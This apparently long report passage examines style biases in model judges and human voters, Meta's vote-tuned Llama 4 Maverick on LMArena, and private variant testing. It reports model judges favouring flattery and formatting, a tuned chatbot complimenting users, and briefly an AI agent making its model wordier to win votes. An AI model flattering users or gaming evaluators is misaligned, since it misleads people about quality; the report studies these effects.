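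Model judges may still favour longer answers slightly more than people do. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) had panels of people and models score the same answers to questions about software code. The models gave lower scores overall, but the average gap shrank from 4.85 points for answers under 100 words to 1.16 points for answers of 100 to 300 words. Length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the gap.

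### Bold type, lists, links and emoji

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They generated answers to Arena users' prompts with seven small open models, selected answers that contained a given cue, and removed it. This produced 200 pairs of answers for each cue, and the answers in each pair differed only in that cue. The "affirmative" cue was an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here are five countries".

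GPT-4 Turbo and six open models trained to predict preferences then judged the pairs. A judge unaffected by the cue would score 50%, with ties counting as half a win. Zhang and colleagues' only data on people were the records of about 50,000 ordinary Arena votes.

| Cue | GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with it | Range across the six other models | People, in Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.5% | 37.5% to 99.3% | Favoured |
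| Lists | 75.8% | 50.0% to 93.5% | Favoured |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 15.0% to 97.3% | Not favoured |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 28.5% to 77.8% | Favoured |
| Links | 87.3% | 27.0% to 84.8% | Not favoured |
| Affirmative opening | 88.8% | 21.0% to 85.0% | Favoured |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo favoured every cue, including emoji and links, which people did not favour. They also conclude that it usually favoured length, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone more strongly than people did. This difference in strength is less clear, because GPT-4 and the people judged different answers. GPT-4's verdicts came from AlpacaEval, where the winning answers averaged 325 words and the losing ones 239, while the averages in the Arena votes were 192 and 160. On AlpacaEval, one answer in each pair also always came from the same wordy baseline.

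Win rates on nearly identical answers also exaggerate how much a cue matters on a leaderboard. When two answers differ in nothing else, even a faint preference can decide almost every pair if the judge applies it consistently. The same preference would matter much less if the answers differed in content. People are less consistent than a model judge, so the win rates from their votes would probably be closer to 50% in such a test even if they cared about bold type just as much.

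Zhang and colleagues did find cases in which formatting outweighed other differences. In one, a user asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers correctly give about 148.5 metres. GPT-4 preferred the answer with more rigorous notation, but switched to the other after the researchers put parts of it in bold. They call the first answer technically superior, though a reader who only wanted the length of the shadow could reasonably prefer the one that was easier to read.

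The other six models differed widely, especially on emoji. One chose the version with emoji 97.3% of the time and another only 15.0%. One model had been trained to reduce several known biases, though its training data had not addressed formatting. It chose lists 84.0% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the model it started from.

### How a few hundred examples can create a preference

Zhang and colleagues also looked at where such preferences come from. They started with about 71,600 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers, and filtered out examples with bold type and lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had bold type or a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested how often it chose answers with that formatting.

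| Added examples, as a share of the data | Chose bold type | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

On a dataset of that size, 0.70% is about 500 examples, which was enough to turn a slight preference for bold into a strong one. It took only about 100 examples to raise the preference for lists from near indifference to 71.5%. These examples were unusually clear because the cue was the only difference within each pair. In real training data, other differences would weaken the effect, but real datasets also contain far more than a few hundred formatted answers.

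Chatbots trained with these reward models also came to use more formatting. Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to choose answers for training a small Llama model with DPO. The model already tended to use bold type and lists, and the training made it use both more often, even with the reward model whose data had no formatting. In a second experiment with a plainer starting model, the effect was larger when the chatbot kept producing new answers for the reward model to score than when it trained on one fixed batch.

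An annotation team that slightly favours lists, or a judge model that does, could therefore be enough to produce a heavily formatted chatbot.

### Flattery and technical wording

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people and models the same pairs of rewritten answers. They studied length, list structure, jargon, flattery (which they call sycophancy) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that both versions would carry any side effects of rewriting.

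Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the same pairs to four reward models and to three chatbots acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

People and the chatbot judges differed most clearly on flattery. The chatbot judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. One flattering rewrite, of an answer about exercise, begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The reward models favored flattery about as much as people did. People's indifference fits Andy Liu's analysis of Arena votes, which found no association between flattery and winning.

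People mostly shared the models' strong preference for lists. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority on about 15% of pairs.

Jargon gave a different result. The reward models strongly preferred answers rewritten with jargon and disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs. One rewrite, for example, changed "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". In a sample of the data used to train those reward models, people chose the jargon-laden answer 54.4% of the time when only one answer had jargon. But jargon was less strongly associated with winning in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. Perhaps people tolerate technical terms in an expert answer but don't want them added to a simple one.

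Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Not all of these disagreements were errors, because some pairs were close calls, and two judges with no preference who each tossed a coin would disagree half the time. The rewrites also changed more than the feature being tested. The sample answer for length adds a recommended daily duration, a mention of cortisol and several technical terms, so a judge who liked it may have been responding to the information or jargon.

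Targeted training can weaken some of these preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward models extra training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. People liked the lists, so training the models against lists made them worse at predicting human choices.

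### One wrong fact or a sarcastic tone

None of these tests shows how a judge weighs style against accuracy. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tried to measure that on Arena-Hard-Auto. They asked the judge to score each answer overall and on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, without saying how much each criterion should count toward the overall score. They looked at how closely the scores on each criterion tracked the overall score across a set of models, averaging over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

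| Rating | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The first row is weak evidence that style decides the verdict, because the judges gave all the ratings together and "style" is the vaguest of the five. A judge that has already decided which answer is better may give it the better style rating as well. The low figure for conciseness is more informative, since it means that being brief did little for a model's overall score.

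Feuer and colleagues' second experiment is stronger because they changed the answers. For each version, they altered every answer from their top-scoring model in the same way, then had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers again. They made the "wrong" version by hand, changing one important fact in each answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote the other versions, under instructions not to change the factual claims.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score | What a score of 50 would become |
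|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, with no synonyms or unusual words | 8% | 46 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 43.5 |
| As short as possible | 63% | 18.5 |
| Sarcastic and irritating | 96% | 2 |

A judge that scores for accuracy should penalize factual errors more than GPT-4o-mini did here. But GPT-4o-mini may have missed many of the errors, since small models judging difficult questions are the most likely to do so. The sarcasm was also extreme, because Feuer and colleagues asked for an obnoxious tone, which most users would also dislike.

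The experiment included no people, so it can't show that human voters would have chosen differently. They might well have agreed with the judge on concision, since people gave GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers a win rate of 10.8% in the human evaluation of AlpacaEval answers. Human voters can also miss factual errors, particularly if they asked the question because they didn't know the answer.

The results for repetitive answers can be roughly compared with the French votes, in which Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold type and varied vocabulary were the two features most consistently correlated with winning. With the model judge, an answer did only 8% worse when the variety was removed. The two results measure different things, but they give no reason to think that varied wording sways model judges more than people.

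### Five newer judges on the same pairs

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five model judges released in 2024 and 2025 and tested ways to reduce their biases. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. Another 50 pairs set a short answer against a longer version meant to elaborate without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178.

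Soumik scored each bias as the share of verdicts for the version with the cue minus the share for the version without it. A score of +1 means the judge always chose markdown or the longer answer, 0 means no preference, and −1 means it always chose the opposite. As a check, he cut 25 good answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version really was more complete.

| Judge | Markdown | Longer, without new facts | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
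|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

The preference for longer answers varied by model family. Llama and both Gemini models favoured the padded answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter ones. With only 50 pairs, chance could move each length score by up to about 0.27 in either direction. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, Flash's is borderline, and Claude's and GPT-4o's are compatible with no preference. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concision, which this sample is too small to establish, but the gap between Claude and Llama is hard to attribute to chance.

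All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer over the cut one, so those that were neutral about padding still rewarded completeness.

Four of the five model judges strongly favoured markdown. Soumik argues that this is a bias rather than a sensible response to readability, because two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time. On the same pairs, the model judges chose it between 53% and 97% of the time. But Soumik was one of the two people, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. The much larger group of people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study favoured lists nearly as much as the models did.

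The results by subject also suggest that readability is part of the explanation. On mathematics questions, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred plain prose, with a score of −0.45. Headings and steps are more useful in a derivation than in a story, so some of these preferences look like good judgment. However, each figure is based on only ten questions.

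### Judges, prompts, rubrics and dates

The differences in Soumik's table come from the judges, since all five saw the same pairs under the same basic prompt. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested similarly disagreed over emoji. Replacing a leaderboard's judge could therefore help or hurt wordy models, depending on the new judge.

Changing the prompt can also shift a single judge's biases. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before choosing, Claude's markdown score fell from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. But a length bias appeared, with GPT-4o's length score rising from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06.

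A prompt can bring a judge's verdicts closer to people's without making the judge less sensitive to style. Soumik combined step-by-step reasoning with a five-part scoring guide and ran each comparison in both orders. Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its markdown and length scores also rose, to +0.73 and +0.14 respectively. Agreement and style scores could rise together if people share some of these preferences.

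The evidence on rubrics is less direct. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored answers separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues found weaker signs of format bias in UltraFeedback than in AlpacaEval. Preferred answers were 13% longer than rejected ones in UltraFeedback, compared with 36% in AlpacaEval. The two datasets also had different prompts and answers, so the rubric may explain only part of the difference.

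Yang and colleagues had lawyers judge answers to the same tasks in two ways, by scoring them against a detailed rubric and by choosing between them directly. The lawyers favoured the higher-quality answer in 54.2% of comparisons with the rubric and 66.9% with direct choices. The rubric may have made them less responsive to length, or it may have missed real differences in quality. Direct comparison was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7, though Yang and colleagues suggest that some of this speed may come from shortcuts such as picking the longer answer. GPT-5.4 also favoured the higher-quality answer more often in direct comparison. Under the rubric, it gave better answers more points but also deducted more from them, so the rubric's design affected how it ranked answers.

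Changes over time are the hardest differences to interpret. Claude-v1 favoured the padded lists in 2023, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for padding in 2025, but the two tests padded answers differently, so the change may not be progress. The findings that GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred bold type and that markdown barely affected GPT-4o also come from different tests. Every judge in Soumik's test scored 0.04 or less for bias towards the first answer, which suggests that this bias has faded. But the test used pairs of identical answers, which Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 had also called ties, showing their bias only when the answers differed slightly. The tests that isolate a cue include no judge newer than 2025, so the preferences of the leading models of late 2026 are largely unknown.

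### The cues compared

The table combines these experiments with the vote regressions from the Arena and Compar:IA. "Rewarded" means that the cue was associated with more wins or caused them, even if it sometimes came with better content.

| Cue | People | Evidence on people | Model judges | Evidence on model judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Rewarded | Vote regressions; concise and detailed answers; lawyers' pairs with lengths reversed | Rewarded by most; GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 neutral when it adds no facts | Concise, detailed and padded answers |
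| Bold type | Rewarded, weakly on the Arena | Vote regressions | Rewarded by GPT-4 Turbo | Same answers with bold removed |
| Lists | Rewarded | Rewritten answers; vote regressions | Rewarded | Rewritten answers; same answers with lists removed |
| Headers | Rewarded, weakly on the Arena | Vote regressions | Untested on their own | Tested only as part of markdown |
| Emoji | Neutral on the Arena, weakly rewarded on Compar:IA | Vote regressions | Rewarded by GPT-4 Turbo; other models split | Same answers with emoji removed |
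| Warm tone | Rewarded | Arena regression | Rewarded by GPT-4 Turbo; other models split | Same answers without friendly openings or exclamation marks |
| Flattery | Neutral | Rewritten answers | Rewarded by chatbot judges | Rewritten answers |
| Harsh or sarcastic tone | Penalised, except probably where users ask for it | Arena votes | Penalised | Rewritten answers |
| Technical wording | Neutral at best | Rewritten answers; choices in training data | Rewarded by reward models | Rewritten answers |
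| Confident wording | Untested | None | Untested | None |

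## Llama 4 Maverick: a chat-tuned variant on the Arena

A developer that knows what voters like can train a model to produce it, as Meta did in the spring of 2025 with a version of Llama 4 Maverick. The case is unusually well documented because the Arena published many of the model's battles and Meta's chief executive later talked about the tuning.

### The launch

Meta released two Llama 4 models for anyone to download on 5 April 2025, the smaller Scout and the mid-sized Maverick. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on many standard tests. It also claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" for Maverick, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Meta used this score to support its claim about Maverick, although the version that earned it was not the one Meta released.

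The announcement's text doesn't mention a rank, but a score of 1417 was enough for second place. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison reported that Maverick was just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added an update saying that the model on the Arena was different from the released one, and that he had missed the wording in the announcement.

Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Llama 4* that many people noticed the Arena's Maverick behaving drastically differently from the one they got from other providers, even with Meta's recommended instructions. He called the presentation "sneaky" and thought Meta slighted its community by withholding the model behind its main result.

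The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) brought the story to a wider audience. Michael Tsai, in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*, quotes its report that Meta's fine print described the Arena version as "optimized for conversationality". The Verge credited TechCrunch with reporting this first.

The Arena responded within days. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, it said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect" from developers, and that Meta should have disclosed that "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" was customised to suit human preferences. The Arena promised to update its policies, add the downloadable version to the site and publish more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. It had also published battles involving GPT-4o-mini the previous summer, and its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face still lists a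 browser for them.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, no rule specifically forbade testing a customised model on the Arena, and the name of Meta's model included the word "Experimental". But readers couldn't tell from the name that the score belonged to a different model from the one they could download.

### How the two versions answered

In the published battles, the tuned version of Maverick faced other companies' models, so they don't directly compare it with the released version. To make that comparison, *Feedback Forensics* ran the released version on the same prompts and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each pair of answers on 40 traits. The "strength" score for each trait is the share of prompts on which the tuned version showed more of it, minus the share on which the released version did. A score of 1 would mean the tuned version showed more of the trait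 on every prompt.

| Trait | Strength in the tuned version, relative to the released one |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | 0.95 |
| More personal pronouns (I, we, you) | 0.94 |
| Compliments the user's question more | 0.92 |
| Friendlier | 0.92 |
| More casual language | 0.83 |
| Acknowledges limits or uncertainty more | −0.03 |
| Follows the requested output format more strictly | −0.14 |
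| More formal language | −0.37 |

The tuned version was therefore wordier on at least 97% of the prompts and gave the user more compliments on at least 92%. Two models from different companies rarely differ this consistently. When *Feedback Forensics* compared about a dozen leading models with GPT-4o, the largest difference in verbosity was 0.85, for a version of ChatGPT that was much terser than GPT-4o.

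The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) also reported frequent emoji in the published battles. *Feedback Forensics* does not include emoji use among the ten traits that most distinguished the tuned version, so emoji were probably a less consistent feature than the enthusiasm and bold type.

Only some of these traits match what Arena voters had rewarded. *Feedback Forensics* applied the same method to 10,000 English-language battles from the summer of 2024, comparing winning answers with losing ones. Winners tended to be more verbose (0.16) and use more bold and italics (0.08). But they also tended to use slightly fewer personal pronouns (−0.01) and to follow the requested format more strictly (0.07), which the tuned Maverick did less well.

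These measurements are much better evidence about style than about accuracy. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of ordinary Arena answers by hand to check Gemini's judgments. When Gemini's judgments and the human labels both indicated a difference, they agreed 95% of the time on which answer was wordier, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually correct. The published comparison of the two Mavericks shows the ten traits at each end of the scale, and factual correctness isn't among them.

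### A question about the time and a question about cake pans

Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, reports that when the tuned version of Maverick was asked "what time is it?", it replied with bulleted options, bold type and emoji, and never answered the question. A chatbot without access to a clock can't answer it, so the best reply would have been one sentence saying so. Surge AI doesn't give a rival answer or a vote, so the example shows the style but not whether voters preferred it.

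Surge AI describes complete battles between other, unnamed models. In one, the user asked whether a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the answer that said yes won. The losing answer correctly said that the volumes differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so at the same depth the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much batter. Surge AI thinks the wrong answer won because it looked more confident. That may be so, but the user may have just wanted to hear that they could use the pan they had.

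Surge AI also says it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That is surprisingly high, since someone choosing by coin toss would disagree with the voters about half the time. By contrast, Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd agreed well with expert raters. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the view that unpaid voters are poor judges.

### Second place and thirty-second

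The Arena added the downloadable version under its full name, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct, and by 11 April it was in 32nd place. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

A fall of 30 places can't be converted into a win probability without the underlying scores, and The Decoder noted that the score differences between models were often marginal. If the tuned version scored 50 points higher than the released one, it would be expected to win 57% of battles between them. The expected win rate would be 64% with a 100-point gap and 70% with a 150-point gap.

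Early technical problems might have contributed to the low rank. When users complained about uneven quality at launch, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said that companies hosting the models needed several days to get their implementations working. But the released version hadn't recovered by late April, when Dwarkesh Patel put Maverick at number 35 in an interview with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Newer models had probably pushed it down a little by then, but faulty software at launch can't explain much of a gap that lasted for weeks.

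The released Maverick was competitive on standard tests despite its rank of 32nd. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points, later revised to 50, on an index that combined seven such tests. That put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about level with GPT-4o. It did badly on a test of long stories, with 28.1% accuracy at 120,000 tokens against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but few Arena voters submit text that long.

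### What Meta said about the tuning

Meta at first played down the link with the leaderboard, implying that the high rank was a side effect of making a pleasant chatbot. In its reply to The Verge, as summarised by heise online, Meta said that it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model.

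Zuckerberg was blunter in the Patel interview. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he said that Meta's team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a Maverick that would rank "way at the top". He said the released version had no tuning for that at all, "so it's further down". He was arguing against relying on the Arena, which he thought was easy to game and unrepresentative of what ordinary people do with Meta's products. His account is quite good evidence of a flaw in the Arena, but the argument is awkward coming from a company that had put its Arena score in the launch announcement less than a month earlier.

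The two accounts could both be true, since a company could tune a model for conversation and also hope it would rank well. But Zuckerberg presented the high rank as something the team could produce by tuning, which makes it hard to see the rank as an accident.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, went further in an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had picked a different model for each benchmark to improve its scores. This supports the view that Meta chose its versions with scores in mind. But LeCun was not a close witness. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he had said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements about the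 company's direction. He also said that Zuckerberg was upset by the affair and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation, which doesn't fit well with Zuckerberg's relaxed tone in the podcast.

Meta was separately accused of training Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests. Al-Dahle denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". His denial does not apply to the Arena version, because the Arena has no fixed set of questions to memorise and a company can tune a model to please voters without seeing their prompts in advance.

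### How much of the gap was style

Nobody seriously disputes that Meta tuned a version of Maverick for human preference, that this version reached second place, or that the released version ranked about 30 places lower. It's much harder to say how much of the difference in rank came from presentation.

The Arena's regression from the same month allows a rough estimate of the effect of style. Suppose the tuned version's answers were one standard deviation higher than the released version's in length, headers, lists and bold type, and very positive in tone where the released version's were neutral. On the Arena's weights, the extra length would add about 41 points and the markdown about 11. Tone would add perhaps 19 to 30, on the same scaling assumptions as before. The total of 71 to 82 points would be enough to win 60% to 62% of battles between the two versions. Losing that many points would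 have moved the leader of the November 2026 table well below eighteenth place.

So style alone could plausibly account for most of the drop. But the estimate assumes a difference of one standard deviation, and *Feedback Forensics* measured how often the tuned answers were wordier, not by how much. The Arena's weights may also partly reflect substance, as its team warned.

The style-controlled ranking from launch week, however, suggests that length and markdown don't fully explain the tuned version's high rank. According to The Decoder, turning on style control moved it only from second place to fifth, with a score of 1307. If length and markdown were the full explanation, it should have fallen much closer to where the released version landed. Subtracting 1307 from 1417 doesn't give the number of points it owed to style, because the correction also changes the other models' scores, and only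 gaps within the same table are meaningful.

There are at least two possible reasons why style control didn't lower the tuned version's rank. Style control at the time ignored tone, and the tuned version was relentlessly enthusiastic. Adding tone and emoji to the regression did lower its rank. The tuned version may also have deserved some of its extra votes because it gave better answers. Training on human preferences can make a chatbot better at working out what a user wants, more likely to add a useful example and less likely to refuse a harmless request.

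Luck and selection may have helped as well, since a later audit counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested before the launch.

Running both versions on the same accuracy tests would give better evidence, but only Meta can do this, because it never released the tuned model. Outsiders could instead take the tuned version's answers from the published battles, rewrite them in a plain style without changing the content, and ask people to vote again. If the plain answers still did well against the same rivals, the tuning had improved more than the presentation.

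The developer Sean Goedecke draws a broader conclusion from the fall to 32nd place, that users might "genuinely prefer slop", his word for long, chatty, emoji-filled answers. He explains the complaints about such models by saying that judging a single answer differs from trying to get work done with a chatbot. This seems right about the votes, but he attributes the entire gap to style, which the case doesn't establish.

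### The Arena's listing rules

Arena's current rules are much more explicit about which model a score belongs to. A model can appear on the leaderboard only if it is generally available to the public in at least one of these ways:

- anyone can obtain its weights;
- developers can use it through a public API (a paid connection for software) with transparent pricing and documentation;
- people can use it through a public service, such as ChatGPT or the Meta AI app;
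- people can chat with it directly on the Arena, as an early release.

The last of these also requires the developer to promise publicly that it will release the model by one of the other three routes within two weeks of the score appearing, and to confirm in writing that the early version is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the table until it can evaluate the public version. Arena also removes a model if the developer withdraws access within 30 days.

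Arena has a different safeguard for models that developers test under an alias before launch. It may use votes from these tests at first, but it marks the score "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes on the public model. In the first week of September 2026, for example, IT之家 listed Google's gemini-3.8-flash-high in eighth place with a preliminary score of 1494. If a developer launched a different model from the one it tested, the fresh votes would reveal the difference even if nobody had noticed the swap.

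Under these rules, Meta could not have kept a score for a version of Maverick that nobody could use outside the Arena. It might still have received good press at launch, because a preliminary score appears in the table immediately, while journalists are writing about the model, and is corrected later.

The rules neither prohibit tuning a model to win votes nor require developers to disclose such tuning. Under these rules, Meta could have put the chatty version in its Meta AI app and listed it as a public service, while offering developers the plainer model for download. Readers could then at least have tried the model that earned the score, though they would still have needed to check whether it was the one they planned to build on.

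### Later cases

No later case seems to match Maverick's, in which a company publicized the score of a model tuned for votes and released a different one. The best-documented tuning since then is from the RSI Arena research experiment, where an AI agent made its model wordier after seeing the votes.

The Decoder thought it likely that other developers used similar strategies in 2025. That is a reasonable guess, given the value of a high rank, but the lack of later scandals is weak evidence either way. People caught the Maverick substitution because they could compare two models with the same name. They could not make that comparison if a company gave everyone the same model that it tuned for the Arena's voters.

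## Private testing of many variants: audit, simulation and reply

A company can end up with a chatbot that suits voters' taste in style even if nobody there thinks about style. Near the end of development, it usually has several candidate versions, trained on slightly different data or with different settings, and some write longer or friendlier answers than others. If the company tests them all on the Arena under aliases and releases whichever scores best, the votes decide which version is released, and that version may be the most accurate or may be the one that uses the most bold type.

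Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that a few large companies had distorted the ranking by testing so many variants this way. Their audit draws on about 2 million battles and covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open models appeared in fewer battles than proprietary models did.

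### Counting the hidden variants

The Arena removes private variants' battles from the data it publishes, so the researchers had to look for them on the live site. From January to March 2025 they ran a script through about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in all. It asked both models "Who are you?", sometimes adding that they should give only their name and who trained them. The Arena discards votes from such conversations, so the script should not have affected any model's score. As a further precaution, it asked a question with an obvious answer, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The site then revealed the models' aliases.

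Singh and colleagues attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found 16 more from Meta on the Arena's leaderboard for questions about images. They could not determine who had made another 14 private models.

Asking a model who made it is not always reliable. Some experimental systems run by the Arena answered that they were ChatGPT, and Nvidia's variants described themselves as built on Meta's Llama. For Meta's variants, the evidence ranges from 73 replies for the alias "kronus" to one reply each for two others, so the count of 27 could be off by a few. But TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark* cites Sara Hooker, one of the study's senior authors, as saying that the Arena did not dispute the preliminary findings when her team shared them. The dates are less certain, because Singh and colleagues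 say in places that Meta tested all 27 in March, yet their own records show one of them, "frost", in battles on 17 February.

The practice probably began before the audit. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model retook the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues doubt that Google could have built and tested a new model within the week, and infer that it was testing several variants at once. That seems likely, though two variants would have been enough to produce this sequence. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, published after the site passed three million votes, counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

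### What the best of 27 gains

If the scores of 27 variants follow a bell curve, the highest will be, on average, about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. This figure grows slowly with the number of variants, from 1.5 for ten to 2.2 for fifty. The gain in points depends on how widely the scores vary, and whether it lasts depends on why they vary.

One cause is luck in the voting. For a model facing evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues calculate the standard error of its score after *n* votes as

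347.4 / √*n* points

With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is 6.3 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would finish testing about 13 points above their true score. This excess is due to chance, and new votes would not be expected to repeat it. If the Arena keeps the 3,000 test votes and adds 24,000 new ones, the excess shrinks to about 1.4 points.

Voters may also like some variants more than others, and selecting on that difference gives a lasting gain. The table shows three cases for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, using invented spreads in the first column.

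| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores (invented) | Winner's lead over the average variant at the end of testing | Lead left after many fresh votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 points | 0 points |
| 10 points | 24 points | 17 points |
| 25 points | 52 points | 48 points |

This lasting lead may come from substance, style or both. Suppose the 10-point spread in the second row has two unrelated sources, substance with a spread of 6 points and style with a spread of 8 (6² + 8² = 10²). The winner's 17-point lasting lead then divides in proportion to the squares, 36 to 64, so about 6 points come from better substance and 11 from style.

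The 8-point spread is also invented, but it is plausible. In the Arena's regression of April 2025, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gained about 41 points. If length causes that gain, variants would spread by 8 points if their lengths differed by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### The simulation and the Arena's objection

Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recorded the best score as they tested more of them. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but in their summary of findings they still give about 100 points from testing ten. By the arithmetic above, the first gain requires a spread of about 27 points between variants and the second a spread of about 65. Nobody outside the Arena and the companies knows the real spread, so neither figure can be used to estimate what Meta gained.

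LMArena made this objection in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that the size of the gain followed from that choice. Its own simulation, described in the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, used identical variants and started from real Arena data. In that simulation, the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fell towards zero as new votes came in.

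The two sides nearly agree on the effect of luck. In an appendix to the revised paper, Singh and colleagues estimate the gain from 50 identical variants at 17.7 points, but their approximation runs somewhat high, and the exact average for their standard error is about 14. They also accept that this gain disappears with enough votes.

The two sides disagree about variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues consider this the realistic case, because companies do not test 27 copies of the same model. Their revised simulation generates battles between the variants and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, which addresses the complaint that the original only drew numbers from a bell curve. The Arena's technical note says that picking the best of several different variants is not a problem, since benchmarks are partly meant to help developers do that.

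Both positions have some merit. If one variant gives better answers, people should get to use it. But a company that tests many variants can also outrank a rival whose models are better on average. With the hypothetical spread of 25 points, a company whose variants average 1200 would end up with a model at about 1248. A rival whose models average 1230 and that submits one at random would usually rank lower.

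LMArena went further and said that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements". That doesn't follow, because a variant that gives the same content at greater length can also gain votes, according to the Arena's own regressions. LMArena was more exact when it said, in a statement quoted by The Logic, that testing helps developers find "which variant our community likes best".

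### Two submissions of the same model

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they submitted some of Cohere's. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small open model, without telling the Arena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. Those scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

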